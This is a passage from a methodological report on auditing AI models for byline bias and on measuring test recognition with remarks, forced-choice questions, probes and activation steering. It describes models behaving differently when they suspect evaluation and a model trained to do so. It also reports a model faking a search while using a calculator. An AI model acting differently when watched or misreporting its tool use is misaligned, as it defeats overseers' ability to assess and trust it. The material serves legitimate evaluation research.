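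On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers credited to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those credited to GPT-4o in 26%. Each agent judged 2,500 questions per dataset, so a name's share would rarely differ from 25% by more than about two percentage points by chance. Codex preferred GPT-4o only on the other dataset, which contained everyday instructions. A third agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen, favored answers credited to Anthropic's models, so a bias toward an agent's own developer can't explain every preference.

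None of the agents mentioned the names in their visible messages, either as a reason for a choice or as a possible source of bias. The researchers did not check the agents' reasoning or tool calls for such mentions. When they told Claude Code and Codex to load only the question and answer columns, both agents' choices returned to the unbiased rate, which is good evidence that the names had caused the difference.

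The comparison in this experiment was only partly hidden. The question didn't mention the names, but an agent that opened the file could see all four together, as in a bundle. Another version of the instructions told agents to load only the columns suitable for a "fair, objective assessment", and that wording could suggest a test for bias.

In an informal experiment on code review, three open-weight models chose between merging a piece of code immediately and testing it first. Each request contained only one piece of code, and a "submitted_by" tag attributed the same code to different AI models in different requests. For Qwen3.6-27B, naming Claude Opus 4.6 raised the probability of merging by 0.19 compared with no tag. But meaningless names also raised it, by 0.08 on average, so only about 0.11 of the increase was specific to Claude's name. When the instructions were in Polish, the meaningless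 names lowered the probability by 0.02.

Another reviewer, gpt-oss-120b, became less willing to merge the code whichever model family the tag named. Its largest drop, 0.20, came from the label "an external assistant", which has no reputation. Because adding any name can change the result, an audit that uses metadata needs a meaningless name as well as an unsigned baseline. Adding a name also changed the results in Popov's first study, where files with a person's name scored higher than files with no name.

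A byline in the metadata may also have no effect. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) varied the identities of manuscripts' authors and found no significant difference in review scores or error detection. Qwen2.5-VL's average score was 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with less prestigious ones, and Pixtral-Large's scores were similarly close. Such a result is more convincing if the models registered the names, which an auditor can check by asking for the name after each judgment. The code-review experiment did this, and its models correctly named the submitter 99.8% of the time.

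Names in the metadata can also reveal the test. Few people would call a file "Document_from_Claude.md", as Popov did, so a model may treat the author's name there as a sign of a test. A subtler name would look more natural, but the model might overlook it.

How the file reaches the model also matters. The service Popov used removed the names of uploaded files, so Popov put each file name in the prompt text. A small follow-up compared this method with other ways of giving Claude one document, an exam answer about economic competition.

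| Delivery | No author in file name | Claude in file name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt, through the outside service | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| Text in the prompt, through Claude's own tools | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| Uploaded file, through Claude's own tools | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

These figures show that a file name typed into a prompt is a poor substitute for the name of an uploaded file. An auditor studying how a manuscript-screening tool responds to file names should therefore upload files the way the tool's users do. The figures cover only one document and one judge, so they can't establish which method usually produces the larger gap.

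## Making the material and its byline believable

Even when the comparison is hidden, a model may recognize a test from a single request that looks invented. Real users usually have a reason for asking, and the texts they paste in usually come from the source named on them. An auditor can take the requests from real conversations. Bylines are harder to make believable, because swapping them makes at least some of them false.

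### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI turns past conversations into tests. They randomly sampled user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. A new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and AI graders with fixed instructions estimated how often each of 20 known kinds occurred. After the model's release, the same graders assessed its real conversations, which showed how accurate the estimates had been.

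The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed automatically. The data excluded conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover the manuscripts and résumés that people usually upload.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of every group of traditional tests. In its reasoning while replying, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of traditional alignment tests. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

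When GPT-5.2 classified a transcript as a test, it mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. An audit of essay grading could therefore look like a test even if every request were genuine.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. A forecast for a new model uses conversations begun by an older one, and the new model might notice earlier replies it wouldn't have written. The recognition rates don't show whether such replies would make it suspicious.

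The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how tools behave, rather than to changes in what users asked. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

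An attribution audit should be less vulnerable to this kind of error, because the auditor subtracts the ratings under one byline from those under the other, which cancels the effect of any simulation flaw that shifts both equally. If a flaw affects one byline more, some of the error remains. For example, a deployed model might look up an unfamiliar organization online, but a simulated model without a working search tool can't.

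Outside auditors can't see private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

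Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also replayed WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies, so the method doesn't depend on access to any one company's logs. They found much larger errors for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks. WildChat is also dated, and its conversations are short. About 67% of those they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The data is better suited to audits in which a user pastes in a text and asks for an opinion than to audits in which software screens files.

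### Adding a byline swap

Swapping bylines in replayed conversations is a proposed extension that Williams and colleagues did not test. The closest precedent is *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study that changed the user's name. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers could have it answer the same real request under different stored names. They used another model to compare the replies and found no significant differences in quality. Fewer than 0.1% of pairs showed harmful gender stereotypes.

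A byline is usually part of the text being judged, unlike a stored name, which sits outside the user's message. Suppose a user pastes in an opinion piece for a higher minimum wage, signed by a union federation, and asks whether it would persuade a town council. The auditor keeps the conversation up to that point, replaces the union's name and has the model reply several times under each byline. Because the user didn't ask for a score, a separate grading model has to rate how favorable each reply is. The auditor should mask the source in those replies, since the grader's ratings may also depend on it.

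Both bylines in the main comparison should be substitutes for the real one. If one version kept the real union's name and the other had a false one, they would differ in authenticity as well as in source. Naming a different union in one version and an employers' association in the other means both are edited in the same way. The unedited conversation can then be used to check whether editing made the request look more like a test.

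Several edits would break the realism:

- **Changing only the heading.** A piece signed by employers shouldn't still refer to "our fellow workers" or link to the union's website.
- **Changing a source that the model has already discussed.** Eloundou and colleagues point out that a whole chat can't be replayed under a new name, because a different first reply might have led the user to write different messages. The safest conversations are those where the byline first appears in the last user message.
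- **Adding a byline that the user had no reason to include, asking for a score, or telling the model to ignore the author.** Each would bring back signs of a test that a real conversation avoids.
- **Inventing background for the user.** Extra detail can change the task itself, as it may have done in Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts.

Finding enough suitable conversations may be the main practical difficulty. If one in 1,000 contained a named source and a request for judgment, all of WildChat would supply only about 1,000 suitable conversations. Removing personal information from the logs may also remove authors' names, which would leave more organizations than people as named sources.

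### Cues in the task and in its surroundings

An auditor who can't find enough real conversations has to simulate some. Souly and colleagues compared three sets of coding transcripts to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by its surroundings.

| Transcripts | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of Claude Code | Real | Real |
| The same tasks, summarized and run again | Real | Simulated |
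| Chances to sabotage safety research | Invented | Simulated |

They built the simulated surroundings on Petri, the tool used in Loi's exploratory runs, and copied Claude Code's tools and the way it manages a conversation. Given one transcript from each of the first two sets, most models did worse than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still tell the sabotage transcripts from real use, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject.

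The near-chance result may not hold elsewhere, because all the real transcripts came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one organization. That organization is an institute that tests AI, so its staff may give their coding assistant unusually test-like work, which would make the real transcripts harder to tell apart from simulated ones.

The same comparison would work for bylines. The auditor would collect real requests to judge a signed text, rebuild them in the audit's template, and then put the audit's own texts and bylines into that template. If the rebuilt requests already look like tests, the template needs to change. If only the requests with the audit's own material do, the problem is the texts, the bylines or how they are paired.

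### When the prose contradicts the byline

A model may know or be able to work out who really wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were 94% to 95% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written the prose. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts by models from eight other companies.

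Claude Fable 5.2 was the best at naming human authors, although its success depended heavily on how much they had published.

| Text | Author named correctly |
|---|---|
| Anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference | 55% |
| Reddit comments by users with over 500 posts in that forum in a year | 69% |
| Reddit comments by users with no posts there in a year | 2% |
| Stories by authors without a profile on Goodreads, a book review site | 4% |

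The peer reviews had never been public, and the other texts appeared after Fable 5.2's training data ended, so the model must have relied on style and subject matter, not memory of the text. An auditor can estimate the risk that a model will identify an author by first asking it to rate its familiarity with that author. Fable 5.2 named 76% of the reviewers it rated most familiar and none of those it rated unfamiliar.

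These figures measure what models can do when asked, but a model may judge an argument without considering who wrote it. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) provides some evidence of unprompted recognition. DeepSeek R1 rated 30 texts, from prize-winning novels to forum posts. In its reasoning, it identified the author or work for six of them, all famous pieces of fiction or journalism. The four openings of novels it identified averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the one it didn't, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8.

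Moëll tested whether recognition raised the scores by writing new passages that imitated the five novelists. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. But the imitations were also less well written, as Moëll acknowledges, so the gap can't be attributed to recognition. Putting a false byline on the originals would keep the quality constant, but a model that recognized the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* would detect the false byline.

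A false byline can still have a large effect. AI models wrote all the statements in Germani and Spitale's study, so every human byline in it was false, including those that produced the largest drops in agreement. The statements were short, which may have made the bylines more believable. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

The study's AI bylines offer a way to check whether a false byline affects ratings because it is false. The name Grok 2, for instance, was correct for the statements Grok 2 had written and false for the rest. If such a byline changes ratings by the same amount in both groups, the model probably isn't reacting to the mismatch between the named author and the real one.

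### New texts, obscure sources and plausible positions

Writing new texts prevents a model from recognizing a passage it was trained on. The safest writer is a person who has published little, because a model may still recognize a well-known author's style, and text written by an AI will contradict any human byline.

Having an AI paraphrase existing texts is a poor way to hide who wrote them. When Desai and colleagues did this to Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate at naming the authors fell only from 16.8% to 10.4%. Paraphrasing also makes the prose look machine-written. Fable 5.2 detected AI prose in 81% of texts where a model had written up or polished a person's ideas.

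A model has no record of what an obscure or invented source believes or how it writes, so the material can't contradict that record. Schuster and colleagues made up newspapers by combining common American titles, such as "Herald", with fictional places. They also invented government agencies and usernames, and created people by pairing common first and last names, excluding any pair that had a Wikipedia page. The models preferred some of these invented sources over others, which shows that a source doesn't have to be real to have an effect.

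An invented source may have a weaker effect than a famous name. When Schuster and colleagues added circulation or follower numbers, all 13 models favored the more popular source. An invented union can show how a model treats unions in general, but not how it treats a particular one. Using an invented union also avoids attributing statements to a real organization that it never made, which is an ethical problem as well as a practical one.

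The remaining option is to give sources only positions they could plausibly hold. This would avoid a problem seen in Loi's exploratory transcripts, where Claude Sonnet 4 changed its ratings when a source took an unexpected position. When an argument for keeping Germany's debt brake was attributed to Saskia Esken, a leader of the center-left SPD, the model called the position "somewhat inconsistent" with the party's usual stance and lowered its rating from 0.65 to 0.60. In another run, it raised its rating of an argument for reform from 0.65 to 0.75 when the source was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind made the case more convincing. The ratings came from shared conversations and don't measure the size of either effect, but the model's explanations show that an unexpected position can count for or against a text.

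Removing such pairings makes the byline more believable but also removes what some audits set out to study. In the invented minimum-wage example, the plausible pairings are the union arguing for the raise, which scored 0.68, and the employers arguing against it, which scored 0.62. With only these pairings, neither text appears under both names, so the auditor can't calculate a source gap or a source-by-content interaction. The auditor can still compare the signed texts with the unsigned ones, but would find only that the two names lowered the scores by 0.02 and 0.04. The audit would miss the largest drops, which were 0.12 under the unexpected names.

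One compromise is to choose questions on which either source could take either side, such as whether to phase in a wage increase over two years or three. Auditors can then present every text under both names, but they learn little about how the model handles a position that is unexpected from its source.

An audit of mismatches between sources and arguments has to keep the unlikely pairings and measure how unlikely the model rates them. Loi argues that models conflate three questions: whether the source would have made the argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. The auditor can ask the first question in a separate request, after collecting the ratings, and then compare the rating gap between sources for pairings the model rates as plausible and for those it rates as implausible. If the gap appears only for the implausible pairings, the audit may have measured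 the effect of an implausible byline instead of a preference between sources.

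## Measuring and suppressing test recognition

The same model can seem to recognize an audit almost every time or almost never, depending on the measure. An auditor can count the model's own remarks about tests, ask it what a request was for, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. An auditor with access to that activity can also try to suppress recognition and see whether the source gap changes.

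### Remarks in the model's reasoning

The least intrusive way to measure test recognition is to count the model's unprompted remarks about being tested, usually with a second model as the judge. Counting adds nothing to the request, so it can't cause the recognition it measures. But it can miss most of that recognition. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, that models without extended reasoning make such remarks less than 1% of the time, though there is no other evidence that they are unaware of the test. If an audit turns reasoning off and asks for a single number, the response will contain no remarks to count.

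The count can also be too high. When a model writes that the user may be testing its boundaries, it could be describing a real person trying to get around its safety rules. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) therefore told their judge to ignore both general doubts about a user's intent and remarks that a web address containing the word "test" looked like phishing.

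The measured rate of test recognition depends on which remarks count. Donnelly and colleagues had their judge separate remarks about exam-like questions from remarks about a user's intent to test the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B remarked on the exam-like question for 34.5% of prompts and never on the user's intent. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it remarked on the user's intent for 14.0% of prompts and on the exam-like question for 0.5%. An attribution audit could prompt either kind of remark, because a bare argument with a rating scale looks like an exam question and an odd byline suggests that the user is testing the model.

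Two counts of the same model's remarks about testing can show opposite trends. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the safety report Anthropic published with that model, notes that Anthropic found more of these remarks than in other recent models. Data from the auditing tool Petri showed the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### Asking what a request was for

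In a fresh session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked for the request's most likely purpose. The forced-choice version offered five answers: routine processing of applications, a test of decision quality, a test of fairness or demographic bias, synthetic data generation, or "cannot determine". In an open version, the models answered in their own words, and the researchers used a keyword rule to count the answers that described a fairness or bias test.

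| Request | Forced choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent bundle | 100% | 89% |
| Bundle with an irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised bundle | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo bundle | 74% | 5% |
| Single application | 50% | 0% |

The forced-choice figure for single applications is the average of the five models' rates.

Placebo bundles contain no racial comparison, yet the models chose the fairness answer for 74% of them, slightly more than for the disguised bundles that did compare racial groups. Offering that answer probably prompted many of these choices. The rate also varied widely between models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing the fairness answer for 96% of single applications, which contain nothing to compare, and Claude Sonnet 5 choosing it for 10%.

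Vohra and Ravikiran treat the open rate as a lower bound on recognition and the forced-choice rate as an upper bound. For the disguised bundles, this gives a range of 2% to 70%, which is too wide to be very useful. The comparison with the placebo is more informative because it hardly depends on how the question is asked. The models labeled disguised bundles as fairness tests less often than placebo bundles, by 4 percentage points under forced choice and 3 in open answers. The disguise therefore seems to have hidden the racial comparison.

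It may not have hidden that the request was a test. Both columns count only answers about fairness or bias, so a model that chose "a test of decision quality" had recognized a test but was not counted in the 70%. The keyword rule could similarly miss an open answer about checking the model's consistency, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they did not independently validate the rule. An attribution audit should count three answers separately: any test, a bias test, and a test of how the model treats sources. The last two need separate counts because those suspicions can shift a source gap in opposite directions.

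An auditor can use both versions if the open question comes first or in a separate session, since the list of answers would otherwise suggest what to say.

### EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues built EvalDetectBench to measure how well models can tell tests from ordinary use when asked. Its forerunner is *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), which had nine models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. EvalDetectBench has 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and asks several questions about each one. For example, one question asks whether a real person or system needed the output, and another whether the conversation seems to have developed naturally. The score for a transcript is

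P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where *K* is the number of questions, and each *v* is 1 if the answer points to an evaluation and 0 if it points to deployment. A transcript that gets "evaluation" on four of five questions scores 0.8.

Li and colleagues summarize a model's scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two evaluation transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4, and two deployment transcripts score 0.6 and 0. The evaluation transcript scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

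The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which partly protects it against leading questions. If the wording adds 0.2 to every score in this example, the AUROC is still 0.75, but the number of transcripts scoring above 0.5 rises from two to three. The protection fails if the wording affects some transcripts more than others, for instance by making ambiguous real conversations look like tests. Because it ignores the size of the scores, the AUROC also doesn't measure how many requests a model would take for tests.

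The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. None of the 12 came out after March 2026, so current models may well score higher.

Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on recognition, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to identify one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

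### Choosing the questions and the transcripts

Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead chose questions for each model from a pool of 20. They tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the one with the highest AUROC. With so many combinations, some will do well by luck, so only the result on the remaining transcripts is a fair test. In a trial with four models, the questions chosen for each model generally matched or beat the fixed set on those transcripts too. Across the benchmark, using the fixed set instead lowered a model's AUROC by as much as 0.08.

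No question was in the final selection for all six models that Li and colleagues examined most closely. Asking who benefits from the conversation was useful for five of them but no better than chance for GPT-5.4. Answers about the same transcripts could also vary sharply depending on the question. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.4 never identified a test when asked about the likely motivation but always did when asked about the origin.

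Models also interpret the same cue differently. One transcript included a request for a business spreadsheet and a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the note as a sign of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical and noted that real work gets reviewed too. Many attribution audits include a request for a grade or rating, so the same instruction could lead one model but not another to recognize the test.

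Recognition scores also depend partly on which model wrote the replies in a transcript. Li and colleagues had six models score deployment transcripts written by all six. Every model gave the lowest scores to those written by Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 0.155 below the rest. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. A collection with many Claude transcripts would therefore make any model look better at distinguishing deployment from tests.

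To find out whether users' tasks or models' replies caused the difference, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the first user message and the first reply, then replaced that reply with one written by the scoring model. The share of variation linked to the original writer fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, so the style of the replies was the main cause. Without the original replies, the tasks given to Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests.

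Regenerating only the end of a conversation, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does, doesn't solve this. The writer still explained 9.9% of the variation after Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using deployment transcripts from the same model family as the model under test. For an attribution audit, the simplest arrangement is to have the audited model reply to both the audit requests and the real ones.

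### Comparing with real use

A recognition rate means little without the rate for ordinary requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two for Beam, the company's open-weight model. Reflection AI used a judge model to count remarks about testing in Beam's reasoning and replies, both on its safety tests and on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Beam mentioned testing about as often on the safety tests as on the WildChat prompts, except on the jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

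The high rate on the jailbreak tests may not be a problem. Beam sometimes wrote that the user was attempting a jailbreak, and Reflection AI thinks this may help it resist the attempt.

Donnelly and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-27B show what an auditor would miss without a baseline. The model remarked on a user's intent to test it for 7.5% of prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. This looks like modest recognition of the benchmark, but the rate on WildChat was 9.5%. The relevant quantity is

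excess recognition = rate in the audit − rate in comparable real requests

For StrongREJECT it is −2 points. Finding a comparable baseline is difficult. WildChat includes people who really were trying out a chatbot or testing its limits, which raises its baseline. An audit of manuscript reviews needs a baseline of real requests to review manuscripts, because comparing it with a general collection of chats would mix the effect of the audit with the effect of the task.

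### Classifiers trained on internal activity

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights fitted to examples labeled "test" and "not a test". A probe could in principle detect recognition that the model never mentions, but its reliability depends on where the labels came from.

Abdelnabi and Salem took their labels from the models' reasoning. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with one request in each pair naming plausible websites or organizations and the other naming obviously fake ones. A judge model marked the passages in which three open-weight models mentioned a possible test. Probes trained on the activations from these passages correctly classified 93% to 95% of new passages.

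That accuracy mostly shows that a probe can identify a passage about tests when the model is already writing it. For one of the models, QwQ-32B, Abdelnabi and Salem also trained a probe on the last point before the model began to write. That probe was about 71% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model never mentions a test, an auditor has only this weaker kind of evidence.

To check a detector of unspoken test recognition, researchers need to know when a model recognized a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases by training Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answers when it believed it was being tested. They first trained the model on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add a section sign (§) to any answer they give when they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it on edited reasoning that left out any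 mention of tests or the sign. The resulting model rarely discussed testing except on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but it still added the sign to its answers.

The sign responded strongly to direct statements about testing. It appeared in 5.0% of HarmBench answers when the system prompt identified the model as an X100. A statement that the conversation was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%, and a statement that it wasn't lowered the rate to zero. Without either statement, the sign mostly tracked exam-like questions, appearing in 99.7% of MMLU answers. It did not track remarks that the original model had made about a user's intent. So a model that suspected an audit because of a strange byline might not produce the sign.

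Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to check three kinds of detector, all built from the original model: linear probes, the Jacobian Lens, and Activation Oracles. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into words the model is likely to produce later. Activation Oracles are copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each detector on two sets of prompts written to study test recognition (EvalAwareBench and Triggers), on WildChat, and on the reasoning benchmark BBH.

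| Detector | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

All three were close to chance on Triggers, which uses Abdelnabi and Salem's fake-website requests. The BBH results are less impressive than they look, because a prompt's first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The medians are also somewhat inflated, since they come from the best of ten probes and the best of 22 versions of the lens.

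The detectors may still work on natural recognition, because the sign is a trained behavior in a single model, and the extra training may have changed the activations that the detectors read. But an auditor shouldn't use these tools to sort individual requests into recognized and unrecognized. A probe that seems accurate should also beat a simple rule based on the prompt's wording.

### Weakening recognition by steering

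Steering changes a model's activations while it works. Researchers find a direction in the activations associated with a concept, often by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for another. They then push the activations along it:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

If the direction points toward recognizing a test, a negative α should weaken recognition and a positive one should strengthen it. Abdelnabi and Salem got a similar effect by adding the direction to the 800 rows of the model's weights that most resembled it.

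Steering changed what the models wrote. QwQ-32B mentioned being tested in 17.7% of its answers to new requests from the same set, and steering lowered that to 0.8% or raised it to 57.9%. Abdelnabi and Salem then gave the models 150 harmful tasks involving a real institution, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University, and counted how often the models used the tool provided.

| Model | Unsteered | Less recognition | More recognition |
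|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Weakening recognition made QwQ-32B safer and Qwen3-32B much less safe. One explanation is that QwQ-32B complies more when it treats a request as having no real consequences, while Qwen3-32B behaves better when it detects a possible test. The steering may also have changed something besides recognition, which the table can't rule out. On HarmBench, where the models wrote longer answers, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance.

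The abstract of the published version, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, reports that steering also changed how much the models conformed to stereotypes, again in different directions for different models. Stereotyping is closer to the subject of an attribution audit, and because the direction varied, an auditor can't assume that suppressing recognition will reveal a larger bias.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) avoids one ambiguity by using a model whose deployment behavior was known. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model to act as if it were deployed reduced the hints, as expected. However, the researchers had deliberately trained this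 difference into the model, and a difference in how a model treats sources that arose without such training might be harder to reverse.

Steering also works poorly against obvious cues. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, it lowered the rate of the section sign from 14.8% to 0.9% on WildChat, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. The direction they used was the most effective for steering, but its median AUROC as a detector was only 0.485. A direction can therefore influence a behavior without detecting it well, and the reverse may also be true.

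*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) combined steering with prompt editing. The study took 200 prompts that small models confidently classified as evaluations and measured how often the classification changed to deployment. Steering alone changed the classification of 27% of the prompts, removing test-like wording changed 48%, and doing both changed 71%. Steering was more effective in the two largest models, at about 40%. These figures measure how the models classified the prompts, not how they behaved on the tasks. For an attribution audit, these results suggest removing test-like wording first, then using steering to reduce any remaining recognition.

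### Steering in developers' own tests

Outside auditors usually can't steer a closed model, so most of the evidence on leading models comes from their developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, covers steered versions of its automated behavioral audits and of tests for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and biology knowledge. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the main result, which is that suppressing recognition modestly increased some misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere.

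Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist with misuse in real conditions than the unsteered tests suggested. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model notices misuse. If so, it would also wonder this with real users, and the steered result would exaggerate the risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic also found that steering reduced the model's remarks about tests but had little effect on unspoken recognition, so a low count of remarks is not enough to show that the steering suppressed test recognition.

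In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models and seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use internally. The effects on its behavior had so far been modest. That may not hold for ratings of signed texts, because test recognition could remove a gap of 0.10 on a 0–1 scale without causing any change that a general safety test would detect.

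### Whether steering also changes the treatment of sources

Steering a model away from recognizing tests might change a source gap that recognition didn't cause. An implausible byline gives a model reason to suspect a test and to doubt that the named source wrote the text. If the model represents these two suspicions in partly the same way, weakening one will weaken the other. The steered model might then accept every byline as genuine, which would shrink a gap caused by doubts about authenticity and could widen one caused by a preference between sources.

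Abdelnabi and Salem's results make this a realistic concern. They trained their probe only on remarks about being tested, but steering with it also changed how often the models called a scenario hypothetical. For QwQ-32B, the rate fell from 32.0% to 7.3%. The steered model appeared generally less likely to question whether its situation was real. Kumar and Chopra's study adds to the concern, because removing a single direction from a model's activity sharply reduced its deference to cited sources. If the direction for tests overlaps with that one, steering along it will directly change how the model treats sources.

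The control that would reveal this is to apply the same steering to real requests, in which the model rarely suspects a test. The auditor swaps the bylines in those requests too and calculates

change due to recognition = change in source gap in the audit − change in source gap in real requests

Suppose that steering raises the gap on the minimum-wage argument by 0.08 in the audit, from 0.02 to 0.10. If it also raises the gap in real requests from 0.10 to 0.13, then 0.03 of the increase in the audit is probably a side effect of steering, and the remaining 0.05 is an estimate of how much recognition had reduced the gap. If the gap rose by 0.08 in both, the audit would provide no evidence that recognition had reduced it. The subtraction assumes that the side effect is equally large in both kinds of request, which is more plausible if they use similar texts and bylines.

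Some checks that take less work can catch other problems. Steering with the same strength along random directions shows how much the gap changes when the auditor disturbs the model arbitrarily. Ratings of unsigned texts show whether steering has pushed all ratings toward one end of the scale, where gaps have less room to appear. Asking the steered model to name the byline after each rating shows whether it still registers the source. The auditor should also repeat the audit at several steering strengths, because a gap that appears only when the model's general performance has started to fall is more likely to reflect damage than a hidden preference.

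## Estimating a source effect when some tests are recognized

Few auditors can steer the model they are testing, and some requests will look like tests however well the auditor hides the comparison. The measured source gap then mixes the gap in requests the model recognized with the gap in the rest. Deleting the recognized requests to fix this can create a gap where none exists.

### The mixture formula

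Suppose the model recognizes a share *r* of the requests under each byline. The average rating under either byline is then

average rating = (1 − r) × average when unrecognized + r × average when recognized

Subtracting one byline's average from the other's gives

observed gap = (1 − r) × unrecognized gap + r × recognized gap

If the model recognizes 60% of the requests as tests and rates the sources equally in those, but has a gap of 0.20 in the other 40%, the audit reports a gap of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08.

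The formula assumes that the model recognizes each text equally often under both bylines and that recognition is all or nothing, although a model may be only partly suspicious. The first assumption matters more. Suppose a model has no preference between sources, but recognizing a test raises any rating by 0.10. If it recognizes 20% of the requests under byline A and 60% under byline B, A's average rises by 0.02 and B's by 0.06. The audit would then show a gap of −0.04 caused entirely by the difference in recognition rates.

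Rearranging the formula gives the quantity the auditor wants:

unrecognized gap = (observed gap − r × recognized gap) / (1 − r)

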